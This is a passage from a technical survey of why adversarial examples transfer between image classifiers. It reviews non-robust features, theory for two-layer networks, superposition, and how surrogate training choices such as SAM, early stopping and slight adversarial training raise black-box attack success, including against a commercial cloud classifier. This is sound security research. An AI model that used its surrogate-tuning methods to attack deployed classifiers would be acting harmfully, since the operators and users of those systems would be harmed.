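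If the two kinds of feature were unrelated, the network would have done no better than chance (10%), but it scored 21% to 23%. With fixed targets, which control for the leak that Goh described, it scored 11% to 14%. On the nine-class ImageNet task, however, it still scored 22% to 24%, about twice chance. Some fragile features thus seem to be tied to visible ones, but the CIFAR-10 evidence is weak once the leak is controlled for.

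A network's training task also affects which fragile features it learns. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) compared supervised training, which uses labels, with three methods that do not. Contrastive learning trains a network to represent two altered versions of an image similarly, another method trains it to fill in hidden patches, and the third trains it to remove noise. The researchers built image sets that contained only the robust or only the non-robust features of a supervised network. They trained on these sets with each method, fitted a linear classifier to the resulting representation, and compared its accuracy with what the same method achieved on natural images.

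On CIFAR-10, contrastive learning kept 79% of its usual accuracy with robust features but 43% with non-robust ones. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, supervised training kept 65% of its usual accuracy with non-robust features, while contrastive learning kept 7%.

Transfer followed the same pattern. Adversarial examples transferred well between three supervised networks of different designs, but poorly between a supervised ResNet-50 and one trained by contrastive learning. Li, Wang and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to a training method. This is consistent with the experiment with relabelled images, which used supervised training throughout, but it narrows the explanation of transfer. Networks trained on the same images develop the same weaknesses only if they also learn a similar task from them.

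### Adversarial examples that fool only one network

Not every adversarial example exploits a shared feature. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, devised an attack that fools one network without fooling others trained on the same data. The network under attack, f, was a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. Ten more ResNet-18s, f₁ to f₁₀, differed only in their random starting points. For an image x with the correct label y and the target label t, the attack minimises

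L(f, x, t) + average of L(fᵢ, x, y) over the ten other networks

The first term becomes small when f gives the target label. The second stays small only while the other ten networks still answer correctly.

Nakkiran tested the results on a freshly trained ResNet-18 that had played no part in the attack. The targeted attacks rarely fooled it:

| Attack | Budget | Success on the attacked network | Success on a new network |
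|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | max norm, 8/255 | 99.6% | 52.1% |
| Nakkiran's | max norm, 8/255 | 98.6% | 0.8% |
| PGD | ℓ₂, 2.5 | 99.9% | 82.5% |
| Nakkiran's | ℓ₂, 2.5 | 99.3% | 1.7% |

A new network also learned nothing useful from these perturbations. Nakkiran repeated the relabelling experiment with the next class as the target. A network trained on PGD examples under the max norm classified 23.7% of ordinary test images correctly. A network trained on the non-transferring examples classified 2.5% correctly and gave 75.9% the next class's label, as we would expect if it had learned to associate the visible shapes with the wrong labels.

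The results support the feature account as an explanation of why attacks transfer, but they show that it does not explain all vulnerability. Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had never claimed all adversarial examples come from useful features. They also added Nakkiran's examples to their comparison of learning and transfer, and the new point fit the existing trend.

Nakkiran's attack shows that a network can have enough private weaknesses to be fooled on nearly every image without using the shared ones. This matters for surrogate attacks because a white-box attacker can exploit both kinds, while a surrogate attacker gains nothing from the surrogate's private ones. But Nakkiran's attack deliberately avoids shared weaknesses, so it doesn't show how much of an ordinary surrogate attack relies on private ones.

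Networks can be fragile even when the data contain no fragile pattern. Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18 to tell all-black from all-white images, with slight pixel noise and 10% of the labels wrong. On a pixel scale from −1 to 1, a simple linear classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. The network was robust after one pass through the data, before it fitted the wrong labels. Once it had fitted almost all of its 10,000 training labels, including the wrong ones, a change of 0.01 per pixel reversed its answer on nearly every test image.

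Nakkiran also objects to the definition of a non-robust feature, because every robust feature has a non-robust counterpart that takes the same values on all real data. For example, if u is a useful robust feature and v is always 0 in the data, then u + 10v counts as a useful, non-robust feature, even though the data contain no information about v. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that their definition includes features that combine a useful robust part with a useless fragile one, but point out that a network trained on such features in the relabelling experiment would not have done well on ordinary images. Still, the definition does not determine which of the functions that match the data a network will learn, because that depends on training.

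### A shared direction for simple two-layer networks

Fitting the data forces some networks to share a direction, however they were trained. Charles and colleagues relied on an SVM for their result on linear separators, and they prove a similar result for networks with a single layer of hidden ReLUs. They assume that no hidden unit has a negative output weight and that the network outputs +1 when its score exceeds a positive threshold.

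The inputs that such a network labels −1 form a convex region, meaning that the region contains the line segment between any two of its points. Take one training example from each class, x₋ and x₊. Moving any input labeled −1 far enough in the direction x₊ − x₋ changes its label. If the label never changed, the region would extend endlessly in that direction from that input. A convex region that extends endlessly in a direction from one of its points does so from all of them, so the line from x₋ through x₊ would stay inside the region. But the network labels x₊ correctly, so x₊ is outside it.

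One pair of examples thus gives an attack direction that works against every network of this type that classifies the pair correctly. However, the theorem covers only inputs labelled −1, and the required change could be as large as the difference between two images. The theorem also doesn't cover ordinary networks, because they have negative output weights too.

Charles and colleagues then trained 50 neural networks and 50 linear SVMs, each on 10,000 random MNIST digits. Adversarial examples made from the neural networks often fooled other neural networks, and they fooled SVMs more often than random noise did. Examples made from the SVMs often fooled other SVMs but were only slightly better than noise against the neural networks. Most of the weaknesses that the neural networks shared would therefore not show up in a linear model, and similar linear weights can explain only a small part of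 the transfer between these networks.

### One perturbation determined by the cluster means

Gradient training restricts the possible networks much further. Consider a network with hidden weights wⱼ, offsets bⱼ and output weights vⱼ:

N(x) = Σⱼ vⱼ · max(0, wⱼ · x + bⱼ)

After such a network has fitted all its training data, continued gradient descent on a loss like cross-entropy tends towards solutions with small weights relative to the margin. In the limit, the hidden weights take the form

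wⱼ = vⱼ Σᵢ λᵢ yᵢ φᵢⱼ xᵢ

Here λᵢ ≥ 0 measures the influence of training example i, and φᵢⱼ is 1 if example i activates hidden unit j and 0 otherwise. Each hidden unit's weights are therefore a weighted sum of training inputs, much as in logistic regression.

*Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (2022) studies two-layer networks whose training inputs are nearly perpendicular to each other. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (2023) applies the formula above to inputs that form clusters. In both settings, a single perturbation determined by the training data can fool the networks that training produces, even though more robust networks would fit the same data.

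We can see why in a simplified case. Let the data form k tight clusters with perpendicular means μ₁ to μₖ, all of length R. Half of the clusters have the label +1 and half have −1. Add up the means, each multiplied by its cluster's label:

z = Σ y_q μ_q, summed over the clusters q = 1 to k

An input at the mean of a cluster with label yᵢ has xᵢ · z = yᵢR². The two labels in the product cancel, since yᵢ² = 1, and this leaves

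wⱼ · z = vⱼ R² Σᵢ λᵢφᵢⱼ

The sum on the right is never negative, so wⱼ · z has the same sign as vⱼ or is zero. When an attacker moves an input in the direction −z, units that favour +1 become less active and units that favour −1 more active, so the score N(x) can only fall or stay the same. This holds for every network that fits the formula, whatever its width, random starting point or values of λᵢ. The direction depends only on the cluster means and their labels.

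The same reasoning applies to gradient alignment. At any input, each network's gradient is a sum of the vectors y_qμ_q with nonnegative weights. The cluster means are perpendicular, so the cosine between two such gradients cannot be negative.

How far the attacker must move depends on how the network combines the clusters. The simplest network that fits them has just two hidden units, one for each class:

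N(x) = max(0, w₊ · x) − max(0, w₋ · x)

where w₊ is the sum of the positive cluster means divided by R², and w₋ is the corresponding sum for the negative ones. On a positive cluster mean the score is 1. Moving the input by −z/k lowers the first term from 1 to ½ and raises the second from 0 to ½, so the score drops to zero. Since z has length R√k, this movement has length R/√k. Anything slightly longer changes the answer.

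A more robust network uses a separate hidden unit for each cluster:

N(x) = Σ y_q · max(0, 2μ_q · x/R² − 1), summed over the clusters

Each unit responds only to inputs near its own cluster. An attacker must move an input from a positive cluster mean at least half the distance to a negative cluster mean, about 0.71R, before the classification can change.

| Number of clusters | Perturbation that fools the two-unit network | Perturbation that fools the network with one unit per cluster |
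|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.50R | 0.71R |
| 100 | 0.10R | 0.71R |
| 10,000 | 0.01R | 0.71R |

Both networks classify the clusters perfectly, but the fragile two-unit network does so with smaller weights. One way to compare the weights is to multiply the length of each unit's hidden weight vector by the size of its output weight, then add up the results. With 100 clusters, the total is about 14/R for the two-unit network and at least 200/R for the robust one. The preference for small weights therefore favours the two-unit network, which merges clusters.

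Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) prove in *Feature Averaging* that gradient descent leads to this kind of merging in their setting. Each hidden unit's weights become an average of cluster centres, so the network is vulnerable to a perturbation in the opposite direction. They report the same tendency in experiments on artificial data, MNIST and CIFAR-10, and find that more detailed supervision can make networks more robust. In the example above, the labels could identify each cluster instead of only its class.

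### How far these assumptions are from deep networks

The mathematics covers networks with one hidden layer, very small training steps and training that continues long after the network fits its data. Deep networks on real tasks usually stop training earlier and may keep traces of their random starting weights, which might explain some of the weaknesses Nakkiran found that are not shared between networks.

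The argument about signs fails for deeper fully connected networks. Every update to the first layer is still a sum of training inputs, but the layers above determine which class a unit counts toward, and a unit's effect can differ between inputs. There may therefore be no single direction that lowers the score for every input.

Photographs also do not form tight, perpendicular clusters. Their pixel values are never negative, for example, so the dot product of two photographs is positive unless every pixel is zero in at least one of them. Subtracting the average image reduces this overlap but does not make the clusters perpendicular.

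If the clusters are equally large, z points along the difference between the two class means. Tramèr and colleagues shifted handwritten 3s and 7s in this direction, which made a fully connected network less accurate than guessing, but a convolutional network still classified most of the digits correctly. The direction that the theory identifies is therefore a shared weakness of simple networks, but it accounts for less of the vulnerability of convolutional networks, which white-box attacks can fool with smaller changes.

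### Superposition and excess dimensions

Networks can also become fragile because of how they store features internally. A network with more features to represent than it has dimensions must use overlapping directions for them, which researchers call superposition. Suppose that a network stores three features, with strengths a₁, a₂ and a₃, along directions 120° apart in a plane. When it reads off the first feature, it gets

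a₁ − ½a₂ − ½a₃

An attacker can lower the reading of the first feature by slightly raising the other two, even if the first feature is hard to change. If a second network uses the same three directions, all rotated by the same angle, the interference is identical and the attack transfers. If the second network instead stores the first two features in opposite directions and the third at a right angle to both, its reading of the first feature is a₁ − a₂, so raising the third feature has no effect.

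This account predicts that attacks transfer when the data lead different networks to arrange their features in the same way. The small-model experiments in *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* fit this prediction, since attacks nearly always transferred when the data had regular correlations and rarely did when the features were uncorrelated. In the uncorrelated case, the networks learned the same features from the same kind of data and still had different weaknesses, which is a counterexample to the everyday argument. Testing whether the same holds for large image networks is harder, because researchers would first have to identify the networks' features.

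A different geometric explanation predicts how fragile a network is, but not whether other networks share its weaknesses. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, examine the set of all inputs that a network assigns to a class with more than 90% confidence. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, this set has about 3,060 dimensions out of a possible 3,072, while the set of real images in a class has about 10. A set with so many dimensions is likely to come close to any given image. Across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional sets resisted attacks better.

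The sets of images that two networks classify as "cat" can both be high-dimensional without overlapping. For example, the two halves of a 3,072-dimensional cube are both high-dimensional, but they have no interior points in common. To predict transfer, we would need to know how much the two networks' sets overlap within the perturbation budget around the same image.

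## What makes a good surrogate: accuracy, smoothness and when training stops

The usual argument for transfer assumes that the surrogate has learned the task well. So far, generalising well has meant low error on new data, but some researchers use it to mean a small gap between a network's accuracy on training data and on new data. A network that classifies 60% of both sets correctly has no gap but is a poor classifier, so the two versions of the claim need separate tests.

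### Transfer as a game between attacker and classifier

Wang and Farnia (2023), in *On the Role of Generalization in Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, argue that surrogates with a smaller gap produce attacks that transfer better. They treat transfer as a game. The attacker moves first and chooses a rule δ that assigns a perturbation within the budget to every labelled input. The classifier then chooses the weights v that cope best with the perturbed inputs:

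maximise over δ the minimum over v of E[L(v, x + δ(x, y), y)]

In adversarial training, the classifier instead chooses first and the attacker responds. The second mover can react to the first's choice, so an attacker who moves first never achieves a higher loss than one who moves second.

The transfer score T(δ) is the minimum over v, so no victim of the chosen type has a lower average loss on the perturbed inputs. This lower bound is pessimistic because the classifier in the game adapts to the perturbations, while a real victim has usually not been trained on them.

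The attacker's rule comes from a surrogate that has already seen its training images, and it may suit those images better than new ones. The attack's generalisation error measures this:

generalisation error = T̂ₙ(δ) − T(δ)

where T̂ₙ is the same score computed on n training samples instead of the whole distribution.

To connect each surrogate with a single attack, Wang and Farnia penalise the size of the perturbation instead of capping it. The attacker maximises the surrogate's expected loss minus λ/2 times the average squared length of the perturbation. If the surrogate's loss is smooth enough, every input has exactly one best perturbation, equal to the loss gradient at the perturbed input, divided by λ.

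Their bound depends on the spectral norm of each layer's weight matrix, the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. Let L_w be the product of these norms and of the steepest slopes of the activation functions. Up to a constant factor, and with a probability of at least 1 − ω, the generalisation error is no more than

c√(log(1/ω)/n) + (B + L_w/λ)(R_V + L_wR_w/τ²) · log n · log D / n

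Here c is the largest possible loss, B limits the size of the data matrix, D is the largest layer width, and τ measures the margin by which the surrogate meets the smoothness condition. R_V and R_w measure the complexity of the victims and the surrogate. The product L_w can grow very quickly with depth. For ten layers, each with a spectral norm of 1.5 and an activation slope of 1, it is about 58. Capping each norm at 1 reduces it to 1.

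The theorem limits the difference between transfer on training and test samples, but not the level of transfer on either. For example, a surrogate whose weights are all zero minimizes the bound, but its input gradient is also zero, so its attack leaves every image unchanged. The theorem also requires activation functions with a bounded second derivative, which rules out the ReLUs that most image networks use.

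### Spectral caps and early stopping

The experiments are more informative about the level of transfer. Wang and Farnia used adversarial training for each surrogate on one half of a training set, and ordinary training for each victim on the other half. They then tried to narrow the surrogate's gap in two ways, by capping the spectral norm of every layer and by stopping training when the surrogate did best on validation images. The table shows results for PGD with an ℓ₂ budget of 5% of the average image's norm, against an ordinary VGG-16.

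| Dataset and surrogate | Change to the surrogate's training | Gap before and after | Success on VGG-16 before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, AlexNet | Spectral cap | 0.55 → 0.34 | 10.5% → 16.2% |
| CIFAR-10, AlexNet | Early stopping | 0.58 → 0.06 | 9.8% → 15.4% |
| CIFAR-100, AlexNet | Spectral cap | 0.79 → 0.60 | 22.9% → 32.3% |
| CIFAR-100, AlexNet | Early stopping | 0.76 → 0.09 | 25.2% → 29.4% |
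| SVHN, Inception | Spectral cap | 0.34 → 0.12 | 19.3% → 33.9% |
| SVHN, Inception | Early stopping | 0.34 → 0.06 | 20.7% → 29.8% |

Early stopping and the spectral cap both improved transfer every time, but the size of the gap is a poor guide to the size of the improvement. Across the three datasets and two surrogate designs, early stopping always narrowed the gap more than the spectral cap did, but it improved transfer to VGG-16 more in only two of the six comparisons. The gap is the surrogate's difference in classification accuracy, not the generalisation error that the theorem bounds. It can shrink because training accuracy falls, which probably explains much of early stopping's effect on it.

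The success rates are low, at about a third of images or less, and we can't calculate the ratio of black-box to white-box success without white-box rates for the same victim models.

### The best stage of training for transfer

Adversarially trained networks tend to overfit, so their accuracy on new images often peaks well before training ends. Ordinary networks usually keep improving for longer, so we can use an ordinary surrogate to test whether how well attacks transfer depends on the surrogate's accuracy or on something else.

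In *Going Further*, Gubri, Cordy and Le Traon (2023) trained a ResNet-50 surrogate on CIFAR-10 for 150 epochs, or passes through the data. They cut the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, to a tenth of its value after epoch 50 and again after epoch 100. At regular intervals during training, they used the current surrogate to attack ten fully trained victim models. Transfer to every victim peaked between epochs 51 and 55. The first version of the paper also shows that the surrogate's test accuracy kept rising late in training while transfer fell.

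An earlier explanation was that networks learn robust features first and brittle, non-robust ones later. If so, a surrogate trained only on non-robust features should transfer better as training continues. Gubri and colleagues tested this by training surrogates on versions of CIFAR-10 that Ilyas and colleagues had altered to contain mainly robust or mainly non-robust features. Transfer from both kinds of surrogate peaked near the points where the learning rate was reduced, then declined. When they instead used victims trained on the altered datasets, attacks from the same stage of the surrogate's training worked best against all of them.

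They propose that the sharpness of the surrogate's training loss matters more. Sharpness is the amount by which the loss can rise when the weights w move by up to a distance ρ:

max L(w + e) − L(w), over all e with ‖e‖₂ ≤ ρ

Sharpness here concerns changes to the weights, whereas the smoothness of the loss in the earlier derivations concerned changes to the input. Sharpness dropped abruptly each time the learning rate was reduced, just as transfer peaked, and then slowly increased. Moving the reduction to epoch 75, 100 or 125 moved the peak with it, and a constant learning rate produced no peak. The timing of the peak therefore depends on when the learning rate is reduced, not on how long the network has trained. This alone does not prove that sharpness is the cause, because a smaller learning rate changes other things too.

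Reducing sharpness directly is a stronger test. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) first moves the weights a distance ρ in the direction that raises the training loss, computes the gradient there, and uses it to update the original weights. Training therefore finds weights where the loss is low throughout the surrounding neighbourhood. The table gives the average attack success rate on ten victim models for a ResNet-50 surrogate and a max-norm budget of 4/255.

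| How the surrogate was trained | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, to the end | 56.1% | 17.8% |
| Ordinary training, stopped early | 70.2% | 20.0% |
| Slight adversarial training | 62.5% | 49.7% |
| SAM with a large neighbourhood (ρ = 0.3) | 85.5% | 48.8% |

The CIFAR-10 figures are probably close to black-to-white ratios, because white-box attacks of the same size should succeed on nearly every image. Changing every pixel by 4/255 gives a perturbation with an ℓ₂ length of about 0.87, and Paiton and colleagues reduced an ordinary ResNet-50 to zero accuracy with a length of 0.5. Better surrogate training would then raise the ratio from a little over half to about 0.85, with the same victims, data and attack.

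The large neighbourhood can reduce accuracy. On ImageNet, a ResNet-18 reached 69.8% accuracy with ordinary training, 70.3% with the usual small neighbourhood and 67.9% with the large one, but the large neighbourhood gave the best transfer. Not every kind of regularisation helps transfer. Increasing weight decay, a penalty on large weights, beyond the value used for the victims made it worse. SAM also helps less when the neighbourhood is too large. In the first version of the paper, the average success rate on CIFAR-10 rose from 57% without SAM to 86% at ρ = 0.4, then fell to 64% at ρ = 1.

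### When the surrogate is inaccurate

A surrogate with 68% accuracy instead of 70% is still a competent classifier, but some early query-based attacks used much less accurate surrogates, and their adversarial examples still fooled the victim fairly often. Chen and Liu (2023), in *A Theory of Transfer-Based Black-Box Attacks*, explain this with a theoretical model in which a network separately learns which inputs belong to which class and where the data lie.

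For two classes, they write each network's score as a product, f(x) = s(x) · φ(x). The first factor depends on the regions A and B that the network has learned to assign to the two classes:

s(x) = (d(x, B) − d(x, A)) / (d(x, B) + d(x, A))

where d is the distance from an input to a region. It is 1 inside A and −1 inside B. The second factor depends on the distance from x to the data manifold M:

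φ(x) = (r − d(x, M)) / (r + d(x, M))

It is 1 on the manifold, 0 at a distance of r, and negative farther away. A perturbation that moves an input more than r off the manifold therefore reverses the sign of the score, unless s changes sign too.

Suppose r is 0.1 and a perturbation moves an input 0.15 away from the manifold, so φ is −0.2. The victim correctly gives the original input a score of 1, while an inaccurate surrogate gives it −1. If the classes are far apart, s barely changes, so the victim's score becomes about −0.2 and the surrogate's about 0.2. The perturbation changes both answers, even though the surrogate was wrong to begin with. To find it, an attacker has to aim at changing the surrogate's answer, because raising the surrogate's loss on the correct label would not produce this perturbation.

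Chen and Liu prove that if both networks have the same φ, every adversarial example computed on the surrogate transfers, provided the original input lies in one of the regions the surrogate has learned. This holds even if the surrogate has learned the wrong labels for those regions. In the opposite case, the earlier models u + 10v and u − 10v classified all real data alike but reacted in opposite ways to a step off the manifold.

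Much of the theorem's conclusion follows directly from its main assumption, because networks with an identical φ already share their off-manifold weaknesses. The model does not explain why training would give an accurate and an inaccurate network the same φ. In the query-based attacks, the surrogates learned from the victim's own answers, which may also explain the resemblance. The proof also assumes that the victim makes no errors on real data. For ReLU networks that approximate f to within 0.1, it shows only that the product of the victim's scores before and after the attack is at most about 0.26. This bound allows a positive product, which means that the victim's answer has not changed, so the attack may only reduce its confidence.

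Chen and Liu also suggest that tight folds in the data manifold could explain why transfer attacks often fail. If the manifold folds back tightly on itself, all the space between the folds may lie within r of the data, leaving no room for an off-manifold adversarial example. They show that such examples exist around every input if the manifold can thicken by more than r before it runs into itself. But a white-box attack also fails where no adversarial example exists, so folding could lower both success rates without explaining why the surrogate attack does worse.

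### Smoother surrogates with less similar gradients

Slight adversarial training improved transfer on both datasets in the *Going Further* experiments, but stronger training can make a surrogate worse. Zhang and colleagues explain this pattern as a trade-off between smoothness and gradient similarity. They measure smoothness by the largest curvature of the loss with respect to the input, averaged over the data, so lower values mean a smoother model.

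Their lower bound on transfer combines the two factors. Let S be the smallest cosine between the two models' gradients over the data, and let σ be a model's greatest curvature at any data point. The argument has three steps:

1. To fool the surrogate F, a perturbation of length at most ε must move the input at least some distance c_F along F's gradient. Curvature can contribute up to σε²/2 to the rise in loss, so c_F is larger for a smoother surrogate.
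2. Two unit vectors with a cosine of S differ by a vector of length √(2 − 2S). The movement along the victim's gradient is therefore at most ε√(2 − 2S) shorter than the movement along the surrogate's.
3. The perturbation is certain to fool the victim G if it moves the input at least some distance c_G along G's gradient.

If the attack always fools the surrogate, the bound simplifies to

P(transfer) ≥ (c_F − c_G − ε√(2 − 2S)) / (ε − c_G) − (error of F + error of G)

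for budgets above c_G. A smoother surrogate and more similar gradients both raise the right-hand side. However, the bound guarantees nothing even when the surrogate and victim are the same network. In that case c_F, the least distance needed over all inputs, cannot exceed c_G, the greatest distance needed, so the right-hand side is never positive. The theorem identifies factors that should help, but only experiments can show how much they matter.

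Adversarial training smooths a network because it penalises curvature. Near a minimum of the loss, the gradient is close to zero, so a perturbation of length ε can add at most roughly σε²/2 to the loss, where σ is the largest curvature. Training on worst-case perturbations reduces this amount.

Zhang and colleagues trained ResNet-18 surrogates on CIFAR-10 with ℓ₂ training budgets from 0.01 to 1, and ResNet-50 surrogates on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, with budgets from 0.05 to 5. Small budgets made the surrogates much smoother and reduced gradient similarity only slightly, so transfer improved. Larger budgets added little smoothness while similarity continued to fall, so transfer declined. ImageNette attacks with a max-norm budget of 8/255 succeeded against Alibaba Cloud's image classifier 18.6% of the time when built on an ordinary surrogate, 35.0% with a surrogate whose training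 budget was 1, and 15.6% with one whose training budget was 5. The best training budget depends on the dataset and the size of the attack.

### Why adversarial training changes the gradients

Adversarial training mixes altered images into the training data, and many of them lie off the data manifold. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this shift in the data pulls the surrogate's gradients away from those of an ordinary victim. They tested this by changing the training data in other ways. Mixup blends two images and their labels, CutMix pastes a patch of one image into another and mixes the labels in proportion, cutout hides part of each image, and label smoothing gives the wrong classes a small share of each label.

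Cutout lowered the average cosine similarity between the ResNet-18 surrogate's gradients and those of an ordinary VGG-16 from 0.141 to 0.103. Mixup, CutMix and label smoothing, which unlike Cutout alter the labels, lowered it to between 0.03 and 0.05. These methods are popular because they tend to improve accuracy, so better generalisation does not guarantee better transfer. The table shows attacks on VGG-16 from differently trained ResNet-18 surrogates, again with a budget of 4/255.

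| How the surrogate was trained | Test accuracy | Gap between training and test accuracy | Success on VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.4% | 5.6 points | 42.3% |
| Strong mixup | 96.1% | 3.9 points | 15.5% |
| Strong CutMix | 95.9% | 4.1 points | 10.8% |
| Strong label smoothing | 94.4% | 5.7 points | 28.0% |
| Slight adversarial training | 94.3% | 5.7 points | 50.3% |
| Penalty on the input gradient | 92.8% | 7.2 points | 55.6% |
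| SAM | 95.2% | 4.8 points | 64.3% |
| SAM with a penalty on the scores' gradients | 95.2% | 4.8 points | 70.1% |

The two surrogates with the highest accuracy and the smallest gaps transferred worst. The surrogate with a penalty on its input gradient was among the least accurate and had the largest gap, yet it transferred better than an ordinarily trained one. These results contradict both versions of the claim about generalisation. They are still compatible with Wang and Farnia's experiments, because capping the spectral norms also limits how steeply a network's scores can change with the input. Zhang and colleagues argue that the cap improved transfer by making the surrogate smoother.

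Smoothness alone does not make a good surrogate either. Label smoothing made surrogates smoother on both datasets but reduced transfer, presumably because their gradients were much less similar to the victim's. SAM smoothed surrogates less than a direct penalty on the input gradient did, but on CIFAR-10 it usually gave better transfer. It raised the cosine similarity between the surrogate's gradients and those of the ordinary VGG-16 to 0.196. On ImageNette, where input-gradient penalties smoothed surrogates more effectively than SAM, the order was reversed. Combining SAM with such a penalty gave the best or nearly the best transfer on both datasets.

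A surrogate's smoothness can also matter more than how closely its gradients match the target's. Against a VGG-16 trained with mixup, a surrogate trained with mixup had a gradient cosine similarity of 0.16 and an untargeted success rate of 54%. The surrogate trained with SAM and a penalty on the scores' gradients had a cosine similarity of only 0.07, but its attacks succeeded 94% of the time.

A more accurate vision transformer can also be a worse surrogate. Adversarial examples made on a standard ViT-B/16, which was 84.5% accurate on ImageNet, fooled a DenseNet-121 on 37.6% of images at a budget of 16/255. Examples made on a version trained with SAM, which was 80.2% accurate, fooled it on 69.9%. SAM may not explain the whole difference, because the standard network was also trained on a larger dataset and with mixup.

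### Tests of the account since 2025

Later studies apply parts of this account to other models, with mixed results. *Exploring Adversarial Transferability between Kolmogorov-arnold Networks* (2025) compared several types of networks that learn the shape of their activation functions. The type with the steepest loss surface produced the adversarial examples that transferred least, as the smoothness account predicts, but the types also differ in other ways.

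*On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) ranked 68 defended CIFAR-10 models by their accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong white-box attacks, and used one model from each tenth of the ranking as a surrogate. The correlation between a surrogate's robustness and how well its adversarial examples transferred was between −0.5 and 0.5, depending on the attack. With about ten models, correlations of this size could easily arise by chance. The sample also had no undefended models, so it could not show the rise in transfer from ordinary training to slight adversarial training.

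The victim's owner can also use this theory. *Tuning for Two Adversaries* (2025) proposes choosing the victim's training settings to make its loss less smooth and its gradients less like a surrogate's, which lowers the upper bound on transfer. The drawback is that attackers who can query the victim then need smaller perturbations.

### Generalising to other models

Zhang and colleagues compared their surrogates to see which properties predicted attack success, analysing each victim and attack budget separately. A surrogate's accuracy correlated only weakly with its success rate (−0.26 to 0.29), while gradient similarity correlated more strongly (0.59 to 0.92). Smoothness and similarity together accounted for 69% to 92% of the variation in success. Adding accuracy and the share of examples that fooled the surrogate itself raised this by at most five percentage points. These results apply only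 to competent surrogates. Most of the networks were over 90% accurate, which left little room for accuracy to make a difference, and a surrogate that had learned almost nothing about the task would probably do badly.

Among competent surrogates, "generalises well" is useful only if it means generalising to other models rather than other images. A perturbation that raises the surrogate's loss should also raise the loss of networks with different starting weights, training samples or designs. Demontis and colleagues recommended surrogates with low loss variance, which is one form of this stability. SAM may achieve something similar, since a flat region of the training loss contains many slightly different networks that all fit the data, and a perturbation that works on one is less likely to depend on its quirks.

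*Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) bounds how much an attack's success can drop between a group of surrogates and a group of victims by how differently the two groups respond to possible adversarial examples. The surrogates only have to match the victims' average response to perturbed images, not their weights or their behaviour on ordinary images. Averaging over varied surrogates reduces the harm from any single bad match.

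An attacker can check for this kind of generalisation without querying the victim. Gubri and colleagues chose when to stop training the surrogate by testing its attacks on a separate set of networks, which they had trained themselves or downloaded. They kept the version whose attacks fooled these networks most often. Choosing by the surrogate's accuracy on new images would have given them a later, less useful version.

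## How similar the surrogate's training data must be

In the usual argument for transfer, the surrogate and the victim learn from "the same kind of data". That could mean the same images, new images from the same collection, or pictures of similar things. Researchers have tested each of these, and how much a mismatch reduces transfer seems to depend mostly on how much it changes what the surrogate learns.

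### Separate samples of the same data

Szegedy and colleagues trained networks on separate halves of MNIST. Two of the networks had different layer sizes but trained on the same half, so we can estimate how much using separate data reduced the attacks' success. The table shows the victim's error for each direction of attack, before and after the researchers enlarged the perturbations.

| What the two networks share | Smallest perturbations (about 0.06) | Enlarged perturbations (0.1) |
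|---|---|---|
| Training images, but not layer sizes | 6% and 26% | 96% and 98% |
| Layer sizes, but not training images | 6% and 8% | 27% and 43% |
| Neither | 5% and 8% | 22% and 50% |

The perturbations always fooled the network they were computed on, so these figures are close to the ratio of black-box to white-box success. All three networks had about 2% error on test digits, and the attacks used test digits that none of them had trained on. With larger perturbations, sharing the training images still mattered far more than sharing the layer sizes. Three small networks are limited evidence, but they suggest that a surrogate matches its target less well when it is trained on a different sample from the same distribution than when it is trained on the same sample.

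Sampling noise may explain the difference. In the earlier model of linear classifiers, each weight vector was a shared part plus noise. Some of that noise comes from the training sample and the rest from the random starting point, with squared lengths s and t relative to that of the shared part. Two models trained on separate samples have a cosine of about 1/(1 + s + t). If they train on the same sample, they share its noise, and the cosine rises to (1 + s)/(1 + s + t). With s = 2 and t = 0.5, the cosine is 0.29 for separate samples and 0.86 for a shared one. If s falls to 0.1 and t stays the same, the cosines are 0.63 and 0.69. More data and stronger regularisation both reduce s, so a surrogate trained on a large separate sample should do nearly as well as one trained on the victim's own data.

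*Transferability in Machine Learning* reports a broader test with five separate MNIST subsets of 10,000 digits each. The researchers trained five kinds of model on every subset: convolutional networks, logistic regression, SVMs, decision trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers, which copy the label of the most similar training images. They then attacked each model with adversarial examples made on the others of its kind. These attacks succeeded more than 94% of the time between logistic regression models and at least 49% of the time between convolutional networks. They succeeded somewhat less often between models of the other three kinds.

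These rates depend on a very large perturbation budget. The attack on the networks and logistic regression models was FGSM with ε = 0.3 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, which allows an ℓ₂ length of up to 8.4. The enlarged perturbations of Szegedy and colleagues had a length of about 2.8, and an ordinary digit network can fail on nearly every image at a length of 2. The experiment also had no pairs of models trained on the same subset, so it does not show how much training on separate data lowered the success rates.

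In their digit experiments, Demontis and colleagues also trained surrogates and victims on separate images, and attacks from most surrogates worked almost as well when the surrogates had only a fifth as many. So for simple tasks an attacker doesn't need the victim's own training examples, although having them can help when the models are noisy or the budget is small.

### The same task, with images from another source

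A real attacker would usually have to collect their own data. In *Your Attack Is Too DUMB*, Alecci, Conti and colleagues (2023) imitated this by gathering two sets of 10,000 photographs for each of three tasks, one through Bing and one through Google. The tasks were to distinguish cats from dogs, men from women, and bicycles from motorbikes. They fine-tuned three architectures (AlexNet, ResNet-18 and VGG-11) on each set, with four class balances ranging from 50/50 to 20/80. This gave them 24 models per task, and they used each as a surrogate against all 24.

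Attacks did best when the surrogate and victim had the same architecture, whether or not their training photographs came from the same search engine. They rarely succeeded when the architectures differed. On the men-and-women task, an attack designed for transfer succeeded close to 100% of the time in four of the eight combinations of matched and mismatched conditions, presumably the four with a shared architecture.

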